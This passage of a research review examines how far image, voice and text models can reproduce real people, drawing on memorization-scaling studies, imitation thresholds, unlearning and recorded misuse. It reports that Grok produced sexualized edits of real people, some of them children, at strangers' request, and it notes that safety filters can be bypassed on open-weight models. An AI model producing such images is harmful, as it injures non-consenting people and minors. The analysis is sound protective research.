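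For faces, the evidence is only indirect. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) compares eleven methods and finds that proper nouns could usually be removed with any of them, while common nouns such as "cat" and "dog" were sometimes difficult. Cats certainly appear more often in training data than any celebrity, but "cat" is also a broad category with many breeds and related words, which could make it harder to remove regardless of frequency. Researchers could study the effect of frequency by comparing removal results with the number of training images for each person in the 200-celebrity test, but nobody seems to have published that comparison. If faces follow the same pattern as facts, removal will work best for people whose faces the model had learned only weakly.

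### A block needs a description of the person

If Beth objects to a company using her photos without consent, deleting them may be all she wants. But deletion does little to stop a model that can copy anyone from a sample, as the VoiceBox retraining showed for voices, because the model learns that ability from everyone else in the training data.

The system can stop such a model from copying Beth in particular only if it recognizes her when a stranger uploads her photo. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer may therefore have to keep the information that a person wants to suppress. TruS stores an embedding of each person who opts out, and a filter on finished pictures would need something similar for faces.

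Building the block into the model's weights still requires recordings of the person and a way to recognize their voice. Teacher-guided unlearning used an average of about 15 minutes of speech from each person to be removed. The altered model responds differently to those people's clips than to anyone else's, so its weights must now contain some way of telling them apart. One speaker was absent from the original training data, so the unlearning process was the first time the model trained on that voice.

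A longer list of protected people also creates more false alarms, because more users will resemble someone on it. If the list has 10,000 people and a user's own photo has a 0.1% chance of falsely matching each one, practically every user will match somebody. Lowering that chance to one in a million would reduce the share of users falsely matched to about 1%, but the stricter threshold would miss more photos of protected people. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* raises the same concern about fairness, since protecting one person's voice could stop people who sound similar from using the technology.

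Such a block works only on systems whose developers install it. Lertpetchpun and colleagues note that users can bypass filters and steering once a model's weights are public. A private citizen who wanted protection would have to give each company a photo or recording, and models people had already downloaded could still copy that person.

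## Comparisons across model sizes and datasets

Developers keep training larger models on more data. If the number of people a model can reproduce rose predictably with either, anyone who knew the model's size and the amount of training data could forecast that number. There is good evidence of such a rule for text that language models copy word for word, but much less for faces. Outsiders can't apply any rule directly to systems such as GPT-Image-2, because OpenAI doesn't disclose their size or training data.

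### Size, copies and prompt length

The best-known measurements come from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which tested four GPT-Neo language models with 125 million to 6 billion weights. All four had trained on the same 825-gigabyte text collection. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a passage from that collection and counted the passage as memorized if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly.

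Memorization rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, and a model ten times larger memorized 19 percentage points more of the test passages. Memorization also rose with the logarithm of the number of copies of a passage and of the prompt's length. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token one. These rates are high because the team chose many duplicated passages. On a random sample with long prompts, the largest model completed 7% and the smallest 4%.

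Most of the effect of model size came from memory rather than better guessing. When the team gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which had trained on other text, those models completed about 6%, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

Later tests found trends in the same direction. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) reports that, among small models, those with more layers memorized more. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that language models recall common facts more often than rare ones, and that this link between frequency and recall appears early in training and then strengthens.

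The rule doesn't hold between model families, though. OPT, a Meta model with 66 billion weights, memorized a smaller fraction of GPT-Neo's training text than the smallest GPT-Neo did, although OPT is about 500 times larger. OPT's developers had removed duplicates from its training data and used a somewhat different collection of text. Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell whether careful curation or the change of data explained the result.

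Prompt length matters for impersonation because someone who has only a person's name can give the model only a very short prompt. A larger model may contain more information about that person but still not produce it from a two-word prompt.

### Exponential data for linear gains

For images, the main reference is *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as animals, objects and scenes, appeared in five image collections, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. The results roughly followed

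score = a + b · log₁₀(frequency)

so each tenfold increase in examples adds the same amount, b. If going from 100 to 1,000 images raised a score from 0.2 to 0.4, reaching 0.6 would take 10,000 images.

Udandarao and colleagues' main results for image generators use an automatic rating of how attractive the pictures are, which is a poor measure of likeness. They also ran a small test of how well a model reproduces real people. They took 50,000 names from Wikidata, a public database, and found only about 10,000 of them in the captions of the dataset they used. They then generated headshots of 360 of these people with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and six volunteers compared the pictures with real photos. Accuracy again rose with the logarithm of how often a name appeared in the captions. Six raters are enough to support a link with frequency, but not to establish the exact shape of the curve.

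*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) extended the method to combinations of objects that had not appeared together in training. The trend held across CLIP models of different sizes and designs. The study tested recognition, which is easier than generating images.

A smooth trend seems to conflict with an imitation threshold, but the two can coexist. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked language models 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Within one tier, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve:

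accuracy = L / (1 + exp(−k · (log N − m)))

where N is the number of weights, L is the highest accuracy the tier reaches, k sets the steepness, and m is the value of log N at which accuracy reaches half of L. Each tier stays near zero, rises quickly and levels off. The harder tiers rise later, so the average over all seven looks like a straight line. Faces could behave similarly, with average likeness climbing steadily while each person goes from unrecognizable to recognizable over a fairly narrow range.

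Across 93 open models, the logarithm of model size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy on questions about obscure facts. Newer models of the same size were not detectably more accurate, even though they reason better. To answer some of the hardest questions, a model had to name the subfield of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations and give one real detail, such as a paper title. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights couldn't do this reliably, and most private citizens have left less public text than those researchers.

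Li noticed that two researchers with similar citation counts could get entirely different responses from models. Models tended to recognize researchers whose work had broad impact, and often missed those whose citations were spread over many incremental papers.

### How much a model can store

A model's size also sets a limit on what it can memorize. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit by training language models on random tokens. Nothing about random tokens is predictable, so a model can only do better than chance on them by storing them. For each sequence,

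memorized bits = bits needed to write it down without the model − bits needed with the model's help

As the team added sequences, the total rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits of capacity per token. Once the data exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorizes less about each item and relies more on general patterns. They predict that most modern language models train on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average item was included.

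That prediction is about averages. A model may divide its storage unequally among texts, and a text that appears hundreds of times in the training data can take up far more than an equal share.

The number of bits a model can memorize per weight also depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates only about 0.8 bits per weight for small models that had to memorize random labels. No comparable estimate seems to exist for image or speech models, so nobody can yet calculate how many faces an image model could memorize.

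### The celebrity threshold as a count and as a share

Verma and colleagues estimated imitation thresholds for models trained on three collections of very different sizes, by ranking people by image count and finding where likeness first jumps. Dividing each threshold by the size of the collection gives the share:

| Model | Images in collection | Celebrities: threshold | Share | Politicians: threshold | Share |
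|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | 400 million | 626 | 1 in 639,000 | 449 | 1 in 891,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 1 in 5.8 million | 284 | 1 in 8.1 million |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 1 in 9.5 million | 385 | 1 in 15.2 million |

The celebrity counts stay within a factor of two, while the share falls about fifteenfold from the first row to the last. If the share determined the threshold and everything else were equal, a threshold of 626 in the smallest collection would imply one of about 9,200 in the largest.

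Chance could explain much of the variation in the counts, but not a fifteenfold fall in the share. The paper gives the error on the 399 as ±3 in one place and ±85 in another. The smaller figure appears to be the error of an average over 1,000 resamples, and the larger one the spread of the resamples themselves, which is a better guide to the uncertainty. By the same reasoning, the spread is about ±95 for the 626 and ±160 for the 617.

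The estimate also depends on the method. For classical painters in Stable Diffusion 1.1, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) now gives 304 images, but an earlier version gave 112.

A stable count is hard to reconcile with Hubble, where planted texts with the same number of copies were memorized less in a corpus five times larger. The disagreement affects whether larger datasets will let models reproduce people who have few photos online. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in different web collections are strongly correlated (0.63 to 0.97), so a larger crawl should give most people more images but roughly the same share of the collection. Suppose a private citizen has 10 photos in a collection of 2.3 billion. If a model needs about 400 images, it could learn her face from a similar collection of 92 billion. If it needs a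 fixed share that is higher than hers, a larger crawl would not help.

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results. Wei and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only the corpus, whereas the three image models differ in architecture and text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.1 uses OpenAI's CLIP, and version 2.1 uses a replacement called OpenCLIP. Verma and colleagues suspect that the encoder explains the higher threshold in version 2.1. They found almost the same threshold in all five releases from 1.1 to 1.5, but those releases share both an encoder and a collection of training images, so either could explain the similarity. OpenAI also trained CLIP on images it hasn't released, so a count of Stable Diffusion's own training images doesn't reflect what CLIP had already learned about a name.

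It's also unclear which images to count. Verma and colleagues count all 2.3 billion images for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Udandarao and colleagues treat a filtered subset of about 160 million as the training data for version 1.4. If the filter had kept the same proportion of each person's pictures, Verma and colleagues' estimated threshold of 371 images for version 1.5 would correspond to about 26 in the subset.

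The amount of training may also differ. If developers train longer on a larger collection, the model may process a person's pictures just as many times even though those pictures make up a smaller share. This can't be the full explanation, because Hubble's models also processed each planted text equally often in both corpora. But Hubble mostly tested particular texts and facts, and a likeness is more general. Extra pictures of other people might help a model learn to connect names with faces, much as the added celebrity biographies helped the models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

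The fairest comparison is probably between Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 2.1, which are the most alike. From 1.1 to 2.1, the dataset grew by a factor of 2.5, while the threshold grew by a factor of 1.5 for celebrities, 1.4 for politicians and modern artists, and 1.1 for classical painters. The threshold would have stayed the same if imitation required a fixed number of images, and grown by a factor of 2.5 if it required a fixed share of the dataset. The results fall in between, so a reasonable working guess is that the requirement is closer to a fixed number, though this rests on only two models with different encoders.

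### Why a newer model may know fewer people

Developers' decisions about data can matter more than an increase in model size. Flux.1 is newer than SDXL and several times larger, but Alper and colleagues found that it reproduced fewer people from their names. Stable Diffusion 2.1 also seems to need more pictures of a celebrity than version 1.5 did before it can reproduce their likeness.

Removing duplicates from training data can reduce how much a model memorizes. Carlini and colleagues compared language models trained on the same web text with and without this step. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies, the share memorized fell from 3.6% to 1.2%. Removal stopped helping at around 100 copies, probably because the deduplication software missed many near-duplicates.

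Removing every duplicate image would reduce Anna's 500 identical portraits to one but leave Beth's 500 different photos untouched. It should therefore help prevent image memorization much more than identity memorization, on which it should have little effect.

Synthetic captions could have the opposite effect. Some developers have another AI model rewrite the captions of their training images. If the new captions leave out names, the image model can't learn which names go with which faces, as with Conceptual Captions. A captioning model that recognizes celebrities might keep their names and drop everyone else's, widening the gap between famous and private people. This is speculation, since no published study seems to have trained the same image model on original and rewritten captions and then tested it with names.

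Filtering changes who is in the training data. A filter that favors attractive pictures probably keeps more of an actor's publicity photos than of a private citizen's snapshots. Developers can reverse their filtering choices in the next model, so a low rate of recall in one version doesn't guarantee a low rate in the next.

### Forecast for names

Within one model family, with the same data and captions, larger models should be able to reproduce a greater number of moderately famous people from their names. They should still fail for most private citizens, who have too few captioned pictures whether what matters is the number of pictures or their share of the dataset. Across companies, model size and release date will be poor predictors of which people a model can reproduce.

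A developer could test the forecast that larger models need fewer pictures of a person to reproduce them, but still more than a handful, by training image models of several sizes on one collection and plotting likeness against the number of pictures of each person. Training the same model separately on collections of different sizes, each containing the same pictures of the same people, would show whether likeness depends on the number of pictures of a person or on their share of the collection.

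When a model's training data is secret, outsiders would need another way to estimate how often a person appears in it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) describes a possible approach for text. The method fits the relationship between a language model's internal features and word counts in a public dataset, then uses it to estimate counts for a different model without access to that model's data. A version for names and faces would let outsiders estimate thresholds for models such as Flux.

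### Forecast for samples

When the user supplies a photo or recording, a larger training set helps mainly by including more kinds of people. It should most improve copies of people whom current systems reproduce badly, such as speakers of less common languages. Clones of well-represented voices have little room to improve on current tests, where many clones already score higher than real recordings. Removing duplicates or names from the training data should make almost no difference.

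Developers could test this forecast by reporting the share of people in each group whose copies pass a fixed threshold as they add data. They should use new recordings and photos of people who aren't in the training data. The forecast would fail if the worst-served groups stayed equally far behind as their coverage improved, or if people outside the training data remained much harder to copy than similar people inside it.

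### Forecast for fine-tuning

Storage is unlikely to limit how well a model can imitate one person. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured the capacity of LoRA adapters, the small add-on files that hold what a model learns in fine-tuning. The adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per weight in the main experiments, compared with 3.95 for fine-tuning the whole model. One adapter, for a language model with half a billion weights, had 550,000 weights and stored about 2.5 bits in each, or roughly 170 kilobytes in total. English is commonly estimated to carry about one bit per letter, so the adapter would hold some 230,000 words, more than most people's public writing.

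The kind of training also affects what an adapter stores. Tan and colleagues hid two-digit secrets in the training examples. Training on the correct answers stored 92% of the secret information. Training by reward, which scores the model's own answers, stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed the secrets. Ordinary fine-tuning on someone's emails could therefore pick up private details along with the style.

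A better base model should still help by needing fewer examples and handling new scenes or subjects more flexibly, but it probably won't let an adapter store more. In the same experiments, an adapter on an untrained network stored slightly more than one on a trained network, once it could adjust the scale of the output.

The number of examples needed also depends on the method. Verma and colleagues needed about 250 images of each new person or style when they fine-tuned an image model, while methods designed for personalization work with a few photos. A fair test of model size would keep the method fixed and fine-tune base models of different sizes on 5, 20 and 100 pictures, recordings or messages from people absent from the models' training data. Friends of those people could then judge whether the generated versions are convincing. If the larger models needed just as many examples to convince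 the friends, a bigger base model would give an impersonator little advantage.

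## Recorded misuse and the risk to people who are not famous

Laboratory tests show what an impersonator could do, while records of real misuse show whom impersonators choose and, less often, how they make the likeness. In the best-documented case, a picture posted online was enough to make the likeness.

### Grok and ordinary photos

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and users of the social network X can tag @Grok under a post to get a public reply. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), @Grok began editing pictures on request in about April 2025. In July, xAI switched to a model that better preserved the face in the original photo. On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Within days, users were having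 Grok make sexualized images of real people, some of them children.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) contrasts this with earlier abuse, in which someone who wanted such a picture had to find a suitable program, upload photos of the target, generate the picture in private and then post it. With @Grok, a single public request replaced all of these steps.

For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between December 25 and January 1. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. The user didn't need to know the name of the person in the photo. In some of Bouchaud's examples, teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request, and other users then had Grok sexualize the pictures. *Follow-Up*, a blog post by the software company Copyleaks,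 describes a user who altered pictures of women at work about 50 times on January 3. The pictures were public webinar screenshots and office photos.

Editing a photo is easier than showing the person in a new scene, because the face can stay almost as it was. These cases are strong evidence that one photo is enough to harm a person, but weaker evidence of how well Grok could draw that person from another angle.

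Nobody knows how many such images Grok made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that it made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The news agency AFP points out that the estimate doesn't show how many were made without consent. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada took no position on the total, and xAI said it had no reliable way to count harmful images from its separate app and website.

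By mid-January, the share of @Grok's images that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Grok's app and website could still produce far more explicit pictures.

X and xAI argued that because the user supplied the photo, the user, not the company, was collecting and using the pictured person's information. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected this, finding that the companies needed the pictured person's consent because they had built the tool and offered it commercially. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) investigated X and set out limits on how the Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots. A picture shared on X and one that a chatbot makes in private may therefore fall under different rules. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the European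 Commission's investigation of X was still unresolved in early December 2026, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

### Whom Grok's users targeted

Bouchaud also had an AI model examine 20,000 images that @Grok made in the same week. The model identified a public figure in only 6% of them. Bouchaud infers that most of the others showed regular users or minor influencers. That is plausible, but the true share of public figures is probably higher than 6%, since such a model recognizes Donald Trump or Lionel Messi more reliably than a regional actress. Some of the people it didn't identify may also have been invented.

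Fontana and colleagues looked more closely at sexualized images. They sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok from February 19 to March 27, 2026, after xAI had introduced its restrictions. Of the roughly 50,000 in which Grok made an image they could examine, they confirmed 1,526 in which a user asked for intimate imagery and got it. An AI model then sorted the targets by public role:

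| Role | Share of targets |
|---|---|
| Content creators | 25.1% |
| Celebrities | 23.9% |
| Private individuals | 22.7% |
| Adult content creators | 6.2% |
| Politicians | 5.3% |
| Other | 16.7% |

These shares are rough because the model assigned the right role to only 52% of the people in a sample the researchers checked, and it often confused private individuals with content creators. Fontana and colleagues call the private share conservative because some people in other categories may be private. But the model could also have labeled little-known creators as private, so the true share could be higher or lower.

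Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so the mix of targets partly reflects their tastes. Even so, the most frequently named targets, Billie Eilish and Sydney Sweeney, each appeared in only 28 conversations, less than 2% of the total. About 81% of all targets presented as women.

Bouchaud counted public figures in images of every kind, while Fontana and colleagues counted only the targets of sexualized images and studied a different model over a later period. The difference between Bouchaud's 6% and the 24% here therefore doesn't mean that users turned toward celebrities.

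### Downloadable models of particular people

Before Grok made editing easy, many people used fine-tuning. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied two model-sharing sites, Civitai and Hugging Face. By the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads in total. Four-fifths of these models were LoRA adapters.

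Many makers wrote in their descriptions that they had used as few as 20 pictures, although some of the most popular models were trained on about 200. One tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so their study doesn't show how good the likenesses were, but the number of downloads suggests that users found the models useful.

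Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 46 depicted women in film or television, 25 musicians, 14 adult performers and 13 internet personalities. The tag also covered people few would call famous. More than 1,000 "Celebrity" models also carried an Instagram tag, and one of these depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there. In a closer check of Stable Diffusion and Flux models, 96% of those made to depict a particular person depicted women.

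The method probably missed most models of private people. Someone who trains a model on photos of a former partner has little reason to publish it as a "Celebrity", and the closer check left out Civitai models with fewer than 250 downloads. Hawkins and colleagues show that people with small followings can be targets, but they can't show how often private citizens are targeted.

Requests for new models also favor famous people. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 paid requests on Civitai from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 323 were for depictions of real people, 289 of them women, and actors were the largest group. Three requesters said they wanted a likeness of themselves and one said the pictures showed his wife, but nobody could verify these claims. Civitai banned such requests in August 2024 and extended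 its stricter policy to the whole site in May 2025, so these counts describe an earlier market.

Flux reproduces fewer celebrities from their names than Stable Diffusion XL does, yet 29% of the Flux variants that Hawkins and colleagues checked depicted a particular person, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants. Users may have fine-tuned Flux because it couldn't draw the celebrity they wanted, but its better picture quality could also explain the difference.

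### Fraud with cloned voices

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) reported AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its 2025 figures. The news site PPC Land reports 22,364 complaints and more than $893 million in losses. Those figures are about 2% of all complaints to the center and 4% of all losses.

Investment scams accounted for most of the money, $632 million, and some used the likeness of a celebrity or chief executive, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. "Distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, accounted for just over $5 million, or 0.6%. These are the cases most likely to involve a private person's voice.

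Impersonations of famous people appear to account for most of the money lost to AI fraud, but losses are a poor measure of how many people scammers impersonate. One fake video of a billionaire can deceive thousands of investors, whereas a clone of someone's grandson is useful against one family. People who are not famous could therefore make up a much larger share of those impersonated than the losses suggest.

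The official figures can't provide that count. IC3 offers "AI Related" only as a descriptor that someone can add after selecting another crime type. The types in IC3 (2026) include government impersonation, with 32,424 complaints, but none is specifically for posing as a relative. And the AI total combines cloned voices with fake profiles, forged documents and videos, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

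Counts of AI-assisted fraud could be too low or too high. A victim who never suspects a clone won't mention AI, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports the FBI's view that its count may be too low. But a sobbing stranger on a bad phone line can also fool a parent without any software, and the parent may later assume that the voice was cloned. If it was, the scammer almost certainly had a recording of the relative being imitated, because ordinary speech systems don't reproduce a person's voice from a name alone.

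### What case reports leave out

Many victims never learn that a fake exists, and others don't report it. By March 6, 2026, X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, where it has about 8.8 million daily users. The count doesn't measure how many Canadians Grok's users had targeted.

Press coverage favors people readers have heard of. A typical headline, from IBTimes UK in June 2026, is *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Lawsuits bring to light some cases involving people who are not famous. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes plaintiffs who allege that Grok made naked images from photos of them as children.

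A website's rules can also determine who appears in a study. Earlier researchers relied on *MrDeepFakes*, a site that restricted targets to celebrities. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) points out that the message board 4chan has no such restriction. A study of *MrDeepFakes* would find almost no private victims, however many there were elsewhere.

Surveys avoid some of these problems. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. Hundreds of students can hear about the same incident, so far fewer than 15% would have been victims, but few of those victims are likely to have been famous.

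It is often unclear which tool made a fake. @Grok is unusual because the request, the result and often the original photo are in the same public thread. Elsewhere, a fake of an actress could have come from a prompt with her name, a supplied photo or a fine-tuned model. A private person's name is unlikely to be enough, so a good likeness in a new picture suggests that someone had photos of them.

### A person with 30 photos, two videos and a blog

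Suppose Clara, a dentist, has 30 captioned photos online, two public videos of her speaking, and a blog. In the table, "risk" means the chance that someone who tries to reproduce her will get a convincing result, not the chance that anyone will try.

| What the impersonator does | Likely risk | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an image model her name | Low | Verma and colleagues' thresholds for celebrities were about 400 to 630 images |
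| Uses the caption of one of her photos | Very low, unless the photo has many copies | Most of the pictures that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion in 2023 had at least 100 copies |
| Supplies one photo | High | The Grok cases, and tests that placed people in new scenes |
| Fine-tunes a model on her photos | High, with more effort | Hawkins and colleagues found models made from 20 pictures |
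| Supplies speech from a video | High with strangers, less certain with family | Barrington and colleagues' listeners matched clones to the real speaker 83% of the time |
| Gives a language model her blog posts | Low for a long text | Imitated bloggers ranked among the five likeliest authors 40% of the time, against 96% for their real texts |
| Fine-tunes a language model on her blog | Unknown | The test with human readers used at least two books per author |

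Hintersdorf and colleagues' tests suggest that a model might match Clara's name to her face and still be unable to draw her, so the low risk from her name doesn't mean that the model has learned nothing about her. If a chatbot searched the web for her name and copied a photo it found, that would be reproduction from a sample, even though the user typed only a name.

A model can copy a single photo of someone who isn't famous. If 300 websites reprinted Clara's portrait from her employer's press release, an image model could return a near-copy of it, as with Anna's portrait. The unnamed person whose face a model returned for a blue T-shirt prompt was in a similar position. An impersonator would learn little from the near-copy that wasn't in the press release, but the model could still return it after Clara had the original taken down, and someone could then use it as a sample.

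Even a few videos of her matter, since some systems need only a few seconds of clear speech to copy a voice. Her blog is less useful for copying her writing style, but it may contain the names of her children and the dates of her holidays. Those details would help more than her style in faking a two-line text message that asks her mother for money.

### People known in one town or one online group

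A local radio host, a teacher or a streamer with 5,000 followers may have too few captioned photos for an image model to link their name to their face. But they often have hours of clear recordings online and an audience that would recognize them in a fake. Content creators were the largest group of targets in Fontana and colleagues' sample, and Hawkins and colleagues found hundreds of models with tags for YouTube, Twitch or TikTok.

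Such people can have nearly as much public material as a celebrity, but filters that block famous names probably don't include theirs, and a newspaper is less likely to expose a fake of them. Their listeners and pupils know them well enough to care about a fake, but perhaps not well enough to notice its flaws. That last point is a guess, because studies of familiarity have used either celebrities or close acquaintances.

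### Does obscurity still protect anyone?

Models rarely know ordinary names, so most people are safe from an impersonator who has only their name. Given only Clara's name, for example, an image model will invent a face.

Obscurity also protects people from strangers, regardless of training data, because most strangers never think of them. Celebrities and private individuals made up similar shares of the targets in Fontana and colleagues' sample, although there are vastly more private individuals. If one person in 10,000 is a celebrity, the average celebrity was about 10,000 times as likely to be a target as the average private person. The sample's role labels are poor, but labeling errors could not account for a gap that large.

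Obscurity does little to protect the face or voice of someone who is not famous once a model can copy it from a sample. A classmate, former partner or colleague already has a reason to target her and probably has a photo. The Grok cases show that a stranger may need only a picture of her that appears in their feed. Obscurity protects her writing more, because models given samples still mostly produce poor imitations. It also gives more protection to the voice of someone with no public recordings, which only people in contact with them could copy.

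Part of the disagreement comes from using "obscure" to mean both that a person's name is little known and that their photos and recordings are hard to find. Clara's name is obscure, which limits what a model can do with it. But her photos and recordings of her voice are easy to find, and only making them harder to get would reduce the risk of someone giving them to a model to copy. Restricting who can see them would help against strangers, but not against a friend who has already saved them. Removing them from a model's training data wouldn't stop either the strangers or the friend.
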